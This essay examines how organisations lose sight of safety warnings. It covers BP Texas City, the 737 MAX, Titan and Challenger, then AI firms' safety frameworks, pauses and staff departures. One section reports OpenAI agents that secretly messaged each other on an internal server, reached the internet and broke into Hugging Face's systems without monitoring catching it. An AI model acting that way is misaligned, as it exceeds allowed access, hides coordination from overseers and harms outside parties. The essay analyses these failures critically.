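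By 2002, an internal BP report had named cost reductions as one reason for the Texas refinery's eroding infrastructure, and a survey of its safety culture supported this shortly before the explosion, the Oil & Gas Journal reported. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said BP had shared a series of critical audits and studies with executives in London and at least one member of the executive board. She called the company's response "too little and too late", according to the Arizona Daily Star.

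The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, helps explain why the executives were not more worried. BP had worked hard on personal safety, which means preventing slips, falls and similar accidents, and its injury rates had improved. The Panel concluded, in a passage that Izundu quotes, that BP had mistaken this improvement for evidence of acceptable process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A refinery can reduce falls with better handrails while its pipes corrode. The executives therefore had reassuring injury rates to weigh against the worrying reports and the rising count of spills that Hopkins described.

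The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator, could have intervened too. The refinery had several fatal accidents in thirty years, but OSHA completed only one process safety inspection there in that time, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*.

BP denied that budget cuts had harmed safety at Texas City, and a spokesperson pointed out to EHS Today that the company's own investigation had not listed them among the root causes. BP had an interest in that conclusion. But it also paid for the Baker Panel, which makes the Panel's criticism more credible. The executives didn't need to know which cause would matter most before acting on audits that reported poor maintenance and training.

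### Who checked the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to faulty sensor data. Barkett and colleagues trace MCAS to Boeing's competition with Airbus, which had announced a new version of its A320. Boeing chose to modify the existing 737, which was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and could spare airlines costly simulator training. The modified plane's larger engines changed how it handled, and MCAS was supposed to compensate.

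MCAS was at first a minor system for rare situations in which the nose pointed steeply upwards. During development, Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. An assessment found each change acceptable, but reviewers judged the changes one at a time, much as Pellworth's staff judge exceptions, and the system as a whole became far more dangerous than the original.

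The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had the power to refuse certification, even though it left much of the safety analysis to Boeing's own employees. A congressional investigation cited by Barkett and colleagues found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers who objected to the certification process. The agency already employed people who could see the problem, so more expertise alone would not have been enough without a way for engineers to make their objections affect the decision.

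Congress later required an independent expert panel to review Boeing's safety culture. In February 2024, almost five years after the second crash, the panel reported a disconnect between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Its members knew about the crashes, but they were assessing a company still in operation, so they had less reason to make their findings fit an explanation of one accident.

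### The complaint about Titan

*Titan*, a carbon-fibre submersible owned by the American company OceanGate, imploded near the wreck of the *Titanic* on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes a warning from January 2018, when the company's director of marine operations, named by Fortune (2024) as David Lochridge, inspected the vessel and listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. In a two-hour meeting the next day with Stockton Rush, the chief executive, Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him four days later.

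Lochridge complained to OSHA in February 2018 under a law that protects seamen from retaliation for reporting safety problems. The investigator had a large backlog and never started an investigation, even after both sides sent in their evidence. He emailed the Coast Guard, which could have looked into the vessel itself, but he wrote to an official who no longer handled such cases. A later forensic examination found that the message never arrived. OceanGate then sued Lochridge for sharing confidential information with OSHA. The investigator later said his office saw the lawsuit as "a big red flag". In December, with no progress on the case, Lochridge withdrew the complaint, citing the emotional toll of the legal battle.

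Lochridge testified that an OSHA investigation might have prevented the deaths. The U.S. Coast Guard called the episode a missed opportunity that might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or abandon its *Titanic* trips. However, Lochridge had complained about an earlier hull, so the link to the deaths is less direct. In May 2019 a pilot found a crack about four feet long in that hull, and OceanGate eventually retired it. Its replacement, built in 2021, was the hull that imploded.

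OceanGate treated people who raised concerns the same way before and after it replaced the hull. In spring 2019, the director of engineering refused to approve dives to the *Titanic*, and OceanGate fired him that July, after the crack had proved him right. Managers sent a contractor home in 2022 after she raised several safety concerns, and one told her that she had "a bad attitude". By 2023, the company had no director of engineering. More than twenty submersible experts had also signed a letter urging Rush to follow industry standards. Their professional society would not send it officially, but Rush received a draft and rejected it.

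OceanGate had sensors on *Titan* that recorded strain and noise in the hull. Rush had often said that a hull growing noisy again after a quiet period would give ample warning of danger. The second hull had become quiet in 2021, but was much noisier in 2022. That July, people on board heard a loud bang near the end of a dive, and afterwards the strain readings changed. OceanGate missed the change because it plotted strain against time; plotting it against depth would have revealed it. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the company did not know the vessel was damaged, according to Fatimah (2025), in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*. The Coast Guard left open whether people had failed to review the data, misunderstood it or deliberately ignored it.

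OceanGate also had a scoring system for deciding when to cancel a dive. Small problems added up to "strikes", and three strikes meant no dive. The U.S. Coast Guard found no dive that the company had cancelled under this rule, and no record of how it calculated the scores. Former employees said that they had left the assessment to Rush. OceanGate could still have truthfully told a regulator that it had a numerical safety threshold.

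Rush behaved in ways that a regulator might expect from two different types of operator. He misled customers by blaming the cancellation of the 2019 expedition on the loss of a support ship, without telling them about the crack. But he also piloted the final dive and died on it, so he probably believed that the hull would hold.

OSHA and the Coast Guard have since fixed the weakness that the lost email exposed. OSHA now sends seamen's complaints to a shared Coast Guard mailbox, which staff monitor in rotation. The two agencies have also begun training investigators together.

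### What an inquiry leaves out

On the night before the *Challenger* launch, managers made a mistake that readers of accident inquiries can easily repeat. They looked only at the temperatures of earlier flights with O-ring damage, which were spread between 53°F and 75°F with no obvious pattern. When the Presidential Commission included the flights without damage, it found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.

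Disaster inquiries can establish that a company ignored its experts before an accident, but they too leave out the companies that ignored their experts and had no accident. Suppose, as before, that safety practice is seriously eroding at one company in ten, and that managers at every such company overrule their safety experts. If managers at only 10% of sound companies do the same, a regulator that sees managers overrule their experts should raise its estimate of the chance that practice is eroding there from 10% to 53%. If managers at 80% of sound companies do so, the estimate should rise only to 12%. Disaster inquiries alone, however many and however thorough, can't establish how common this is at sound companies.

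Barkett and colleagues say they chose *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because they wanted exhaustive records of internal decisions, which organisations that have not failed do not release. Sedlar and others' 2023 review of high-risk industries has a similar limit, because its findings depend on which organisations the original researchers chose to study. To show that normalization of deviance exists wherever organisations manage risk under competitive pressure, the review would need equally close studies of organisations that faced such pressure and stayed safe.

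The inquiries contain a few hints about the missing cases. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board noted that the Baker Panel found "material deficiencies" in process safety at all five of BP's American refineries. Only one had suffered the explosion that led to the inquiry, so the deficiencies, though real, were a poor guide to which refinery would explode, or when. At NASA, the official who signed the 1983 waiver recalled that people had considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things" in the programme. If so, they worried more about other parts of the shuttle, which did not destroy *Challenger*, and the inquiry had little reason to describe those worries in as much detail.

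Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In an inquiry, it affects which of thousands of memos investigators consider important, and it can also affect the statistics. For example, the Commission's temperature comparison covers only the field joints, the kind that failed on *Challenger*. Its list of flights also records damage to the nozzle joints, and including these makes the warning from temperature much weaker.

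| Joints counted | Damaged flights at 63°F or below | Damaged flights at 66°F or above | Chance that all four coldest flights would be damaged if temperature made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | About 1 in 300 |
| Field and nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | About 1 in 11 |

An analyst who did not know which joint would fail might have chosen either row. The first was the better choice, because Thiokol had concluded by August 1985 that the field joints posed the greatest risk. The company had also found in bench tests that the rubber lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds at 75°F and for more than ten minutes at 50°F. Even so, the evidence before the launch was less one-sided than it looks in the Commission's comparison.

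The U.S. Coast Guard report also relies on hindsight in places. It concludes that the disaster would probably not have happened if OceanGate had followed its own safety manual and encouraged staff to speak up. It makes similar claims about having a safety director and better pilot training. These claims are plausible, but investigators cannot test them, and the more failures an inquiry finds, the harder it is to tell which mattered.

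### Evidence that hindsight did not create

Some of the evidence is much stronger because it dates from before the accident. Investigators may have picked Ray's memos and Lochridge's inspection report out of a large archive, but they did not write them. These documents prove that qualified people saw a specific danger, put it in writing and got no adequate response, which is enough to reject the excuse that nobody could have known. They don't prove that a manager should have believed every such memo, because the inquiries don't include a count of equally urgent warnings that turned out to be wrong.

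The strongest signs are those where an organisation broke a limit it had set for itself. Thiokol said that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and then one lost 0.171. Rush said that new noise from a quiet hull would be a warning, and then the hull grew noisy. In both cases, the people in charge had said beforehand what would count as bad news, so an outsider could have recognised it at the time without much engineering knowledge. The argument does not depend on how often such signs precede a disaster, because a safety decision needs a new justification whenever a result contradicts the reasoning behind it.

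The inquiries also document how warnings got lost. An 18-page analysis became one page, an email went to the wrong official, and a database listed an unsolved problem as closed. These findings are less vulnerable to hindsight than claims about what would have saved lives, because each lapse would have been a fault even if the shuttle had landed safely and *Titan* had returned to the surface. An inspector can look for similar faults in a company that has never had an accident by picking a few serious warnings and tracing each from the person who wrote it to the person who could have acted on it.

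Such questions would have taken little effort to ask before either disaster. NASA could have asked Thiokol in July 1985 why it still trusted its calculation, and OSHA could have phoned the Coast Guard in 2018. At Pellworth, an inspector could start with the first version of the framework, which required tests on the final model. The inspector could then ask what the company had expected to go wrong if it tested anything else.

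## What AI companies' own documents show

AI companies use frontier safety frameworks to set themselves limits in advance, much as Thiokol did for its O-rings. Anthropic and OpenAI have revised their frameworks and published their reasons.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level, once a model passed a capability threshold. If its safety procedures could not keep up, the company had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic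 harm without adequate safeguards.

By then Anthropic had changed many details, as the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows. In October 2024 it allowed six months' worth of model improvements between full assessments instead of three, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. It also stopped naming the tests in advance and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far from the threshold. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. These edits are about as large as Pellworth's, but Anthropic announced them as changes and also added requirements, including a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

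The rewrite of 24 February 2026 was much bigger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It also promises to delay if all competitors with comparable models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In place of the old promise, Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals and not hard commitments.

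Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the rewrite. First, the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

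Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense under competitive conditions, according to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME this was especially so "if competitors are blazing ahead".

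Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and it pointed out that it could have technically kept its promise by defining them in a way that made compliance easy. It decided that this would violate the intended spirit of the policy. That decision counts in its favour, because a quiet redefinition would have been much harder for outsiders to notice than an announced retreat from the promise.

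According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close observers concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said exactly this about the company on more than a dozen occasions.

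The critics make a good point that a promise to pause regardless of what rivals do only matters when rivals keep going, so having determined rivals is a poor reason to drop it. Anthropic's better argument is that it had expected governments to coordinate the hardest safeguards by the time it needed them, and they had not. But Anthropic dropped the promise before it faced the situation it feared, in which it would pause while careless rivals overtook it. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen".

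Later edits strengthened the policy in some ways and weakened it in others. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other situations too, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that advises on changes to the policy, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed the guaranteed readership of its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, citing sensitive information and the company's growth.

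### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements, provided that it has rigorously confirmed the facts, finds that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support this claim.

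OpenAI's reason is that a careless release elsewhere would raise the risk for everybody and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. This is sound up to a point, because refusing to help a criminal prevents little harm if he can get the same help from an unguarded model. But the rival would partly determine how far OpenAI could relax its safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and OpenAI stood at 90 when a rival released a model at 50. OpenAI could then drop to 51 and still be more protective than the rival, limited only by its own assessment of the overall risk.

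This clause is narrower than Anthropic's later change, because it applies only after a rival has acted. The same revision made some demands stricter. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from ailabwatch, calls the document "clearly better but underspecified" and praises its attention to models that might act against their developers' wishes inside the company. But OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and moved it to other policies, arguing that the problem needed society-wide solutions.

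### Learning or erosion?

Barkett and colleagues suggest checking which kinds of events policy revisions follow. A learning company's revisions should follow new safety information, such as test results or incidents, whereas revisions at a company where deviance is becoming normal should follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch. The researchers also predict that normalization will make the language more permissive and provisions about competitors more entrenched, while learning will lead a company to qualify or strengthen its thresholds.

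The table applies the test to three revisions.

| Revision | Main loosening | Sign of learning | Sign of erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 15 April 2025 | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a risky model | A year's experience of testing, and models close to dangerous capabilities | The clause itself concerns rivals, and the press had just reported shorter safety reviews |
| Anthropic, 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | A new analysis of who might misuse or steal a model | Anthropic put the standard into effect the same month |
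| Anthropic, 24 February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Ambiguous tests and unattainable security | The company cited competition |

The test gives a mixed result for OpenAI's revision. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that the revision came shortly after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews. But those reports concern practice and do not establish why OpenAI changed the text. The new requirements for misaligned models look like learning. Since one document can contain both learning and erosion, it makes more sense to judge each edit separately.

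Anthropic's edit of May 2025 does not fit Barkett and colleagues' test. The company argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of stealing one did not change the risk much. That argument is reasoned, but the change log mentions no new incident or test result behind it, and no competitor. The timing is suspicious because Anthropic relaxed a standard in the month it first had to meet it, but the test does not cover a company's own deadlines.

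The February 2026 rewrite gives the clearest sign of erosion. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. But Anthropic also says it learned that pausing unilaterally might leave the world less safe. If that is true, the revision counts as both learning and a response to competitors. To apply the test, a regulator would first have to judge Anthropic's argument on its merits, which the date of the revision cannot settle.

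The second prediction is also hard to apply. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for models that automate AI research. It explained that a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stayed constant or slowed. The company said it had always meant the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. Readers could disagree about whether the revision clarified the threshold or weakened it.

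The timing of a policy revision is weak evidence that a rival's launch prompted it, because launches are so frequent. Suppose rivals launch major models at random, about once a month on average. Then about 63% of revisions would come within a month after a launch by chance. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. Even if seven or more of those revisions had come that soon after a launch, chance alone would produce such a result about one time in seven. Researchers could learn more by comparing edits that loosen a policy with edits that tighten it, across many companies. If launches come shortly before loosening edits much more often than before tightening edits, the frequency of launches would not explain the difference.

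### Scoring the documents

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have made up much of the shortfall without solving new scientific problems.

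The gap was widest for risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best available practices would have earned 75% in this area, but the median company scored 20%. Most frameworks did not provide for an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let companies weaken their standards together. Some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and where a company kept no change log, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was adapting its commitments or backing away from them.

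Of the six parts of the governance score, risk culture is the most closely related to qualitative warning signs. But the scorers assessed only what companies had written, and they checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A company can earn credit for promising to protect staff who raise concerns, even if its managers punish those who do. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgment and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their study is best used to find out what a company's written commitments still allow it to do.

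Coggins and others looked more closely at that freedom in one company's text. Their 2025 paper, which Barkett and colleagues cite, is titled *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They reached that conclusion through affordance analysis, which examines what a text demands of people and what it merely encourages or allows. The framework gives them some support, since OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the safeguards that an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, although a board committee oversees those leaders. The finding covers only what the framework guarantees, and a company may do much more than that.

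For a July 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. They called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each.

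Semafor reports that Google DeepMind had adopted a framework broadly similar to Anthropic's, and that its chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. Elon Musk's xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade. It did not answer the institute's survey, so its grade depended on public material. Mistral, a French company, also did not answer the survey and received a failing grade. It objected that the method penalised developers who publish their models for others to adapt and inspect.

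Axios points out that the panel included several prominent researchers and advocates who were already deeply worried about advanced AI. That makes the letter grades less reliable than the finding about pause commitments, which readers can check, at least for Anthropic, against the text of the company's policy.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

A company that follows its safety framework even when compliance is expensive is treating it as more than publicity. Compliance became expensive for OpenAI with Astra, a model it was preparing for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

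Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned such run remained on hold. OpenAI also required closer monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It said the delays and costs to its research were great. OpenAI did not conclude until 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that Astra had in fact reached the threshold.

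OpenAI therefore acted on test results and expert opinion while the measurement was still uncertain. Anthropic says it also applied the stricter safeguards when its models approached its biological thresholds, without being sure they were necessary. The two companies with the most elaborate thresholds have both found that they sometimes need to act before they know whether a model has crossed one.

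It is less clear that the framework caused OpenAI's pause. The company named two reasons, the possible Critical rating and the July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the pause as something the company had always said it would do if capabilities outran safety. But some Astra training continued where it met the new security requirements, although the framework describes halting development until the company has specified Critical safeguards. In April 2025, OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting it in August 2026.

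Outsiders could at least hold the company to its own words. In July, experts quoted by Fortune had argued from the published text that OpenAI might already have exceeded a limit it had set for itself. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. Such fines also give companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

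A company may also pause without having promised to. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revealed by early September 2026 that it too had temporarily paused some advanced training amid concerns about rogue AI agents. Six months earlier, it had removed its unilateral commitment to pause. Its written policy had become weaker, yet this time the company did what the old text might have required, which is a reason not to treat a weaker document as proof of weaker practice.

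### What the frameworks left out

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains details of safety practice that companies rarely publish. It reports that during training runs in May 2026, AI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving messages for one another on an internal software server. They also found a way onto the internet. An internal team noticed both in late May.

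More signs followed on Saturday 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, according to the technical report OpenAI published alongside its summary. A week later the agents' activity crashed the server. The security team repaired it, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July.

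Two of Turner's reasons why warnings fail apply almost exactly here. Different people held different pieces of the information, and the company had no category for what they had seen. OpenAI concluded that such behaviour does not always fit its usual types of safety or security incident, and that responding can require several specialist teams. It is now defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or allow it to restart.

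OpenAI also did not run monitors on these evaluations to check the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, although it used such monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. It later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

The company at fault wrote this account after it knew the outcome. OpenAI's summary says some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have". Neither document says how many similar alerts on-call staff had correctly judged harmless, so it is hard to know how unreasonable their advice was on 27 June. But the dates and decisions are specific and embarrassing, which makes them more credible than a general statement that the company takes safety seriously.

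OpenAI described the safeguards in its framework's appendix as illustrative and not a definitive checklist, so a reader could not work out which of them covered a particular internal evaluation. A company's documents may not even show whether a safety team still exists. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), and the published framework would read the same in either case.

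Outside checks help only if they examine more than whether a company followed its procedures. About once a year, Anthropic promises to commission a review of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, and it specifies that the reviewers will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Pellworth, which completed all its required tests before its fourth release and filed a form for every exception, could probably pass such a review.

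## What AI company staff and directors have reported and done

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive because they no longer trusted what he told them. A review of procedures could not have settled that problem, and the directors had no measurement to cite as evidence. He was reinstated five days later. Since then, staff have continued to leave the leading AI companies and describe publicly what worried them there.

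### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, a nonprofit board of six directors controlled OpenAI. The directors owed their duty to the organisation's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, not to investors, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November, four of them dismissed Sam Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples.

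Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes an investigation in The Atlantic, based on more than 90 interviews with past and present staff, which reported that Altman "had not been forthcoming" with the directors "about a range of issues". These included a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body with Microsoft that reviewed new models before release. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

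According to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever had been collecting evidence for about a year, and he and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had long discussed removing Altman. In the *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever*, recorded in October 2025, he confirmed that he had sent a 52-page memo only to the independent directors. He feared that if Altman heard of the discussions, he would find a way to shut them down.

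Most of the examples could be innocent. OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a modest research preview, for instance, and a busy chief executive might not have mentioned it. The directors worried about how the examples fitted together. Toner described them at a later trial as "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to oversight, Fortune (2026) reports. Since managers filter what directors hear, directors have good reason to take a lack of candour more seriously than most warning signs.

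Altman's dismissal failed because the people whose cooperation it depended on did not accept it. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, later testified that the firing was "amateur city" and that he "never got clarity" about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Many employees were also about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk, so the letter is a poor measure of how much they trusted Altman.

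Sutskever and Murati both signed it. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the board's actions, and he voted to reinstate Altman. He has since explained that he didn't want the company destroyed. That is a reason to think the directors misjudged the consequences of acting, but it isn't evidence of whether they misjudged Altman.

OpenAI's new board then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board had been entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it. They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to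 respond.

The criticism of the directors' haste is hard to dispute. Whether safety played a part in their decision depends on what counts as a safety concern. No director is known to have objected to a particular model, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, said at the time that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety. But a chief executive who misinforms directors about safety processes gives them a reason to worry about safety practice, even if every product has been harmless so far. OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot check how the lawyers dealt with this point.

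Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026. Murati testified that Altman had a habit of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that McCauley said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about OpenAI when she joined its board in 2018. Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

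These witnesses spoke under oath, which makes their accounts more credible than anonymous remarks to a reporter. But Murati and Sutskever had a competing interest, because both had founded rival companies, although Sutskever still had a financial stake in OpenAI and so had something to lose by damaging it. Their accounts are also not independent, because most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, and he acknowledged that he knew of some events only second-hand. The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

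The directors had less drastic options than dismissal. They could have hired the law firm before the decision instead of leaving that to their successors, or required the Deployment Safety Board to send them its approvals directly. They could also have prepared a statement with three dated examples, which would have given employees and Microsoft something to assess. They acted quickly because they feared an inquiry would give Altman time to organise against them. That fear was reasonable, since he had tried that autumn to have Toner removed over an academic paper she had co-written. But it was also a reason to secure support from senior staff and investors first, because anyone who could block an inquiry could also reverse a dismissal.

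### What departing staff have described

People who leave AI companies often criticize both the companies' practices, such as how long testers had or whether a monitor worked, and their strategy, such as whether anybody should be building these systems so fast. An inspector can check claims about practice. Disagreements over strategy may matter more to the world, but two people can agree on every fact about a company and still disagree about its strategy, so these disagreements are weak evidence that safety practice is eroding there.

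Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend), resigned in May 2024. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. He had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities, which is a matter of strategy. He also wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, so a director could have quickly compared the promise with the allocation.

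A more specific complaint about practice followed two months later. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week, and had planned the launch party before anybody knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that the team had met its commitments, but that this was not the best way to do it. Both accounts could be true. Pellworth also completed all its required tests before its fourth release, and did so in a single week.

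Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, described a slower change. He told Fortune (2024) that people focused on the safety of highly capable AI were "being increasingly marginalized". His concerns began before the board crisis, but he thought the departure of safety-minded directors had "sealed the deal". He also said he had no access to what was happening behind the scenes, so his account of his colleagues' position is more useful than his explanation for it.

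In 2026 the departures spread to Anthropic. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research, left in February with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Sharma wrote of having repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving, so a regulator could do little with the letter.

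Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, after three years of research on training AI models there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. His objection is almost entirely to strategy, so if he is right, Anthropic could follow all of its safety rules and still be acting recklessly.

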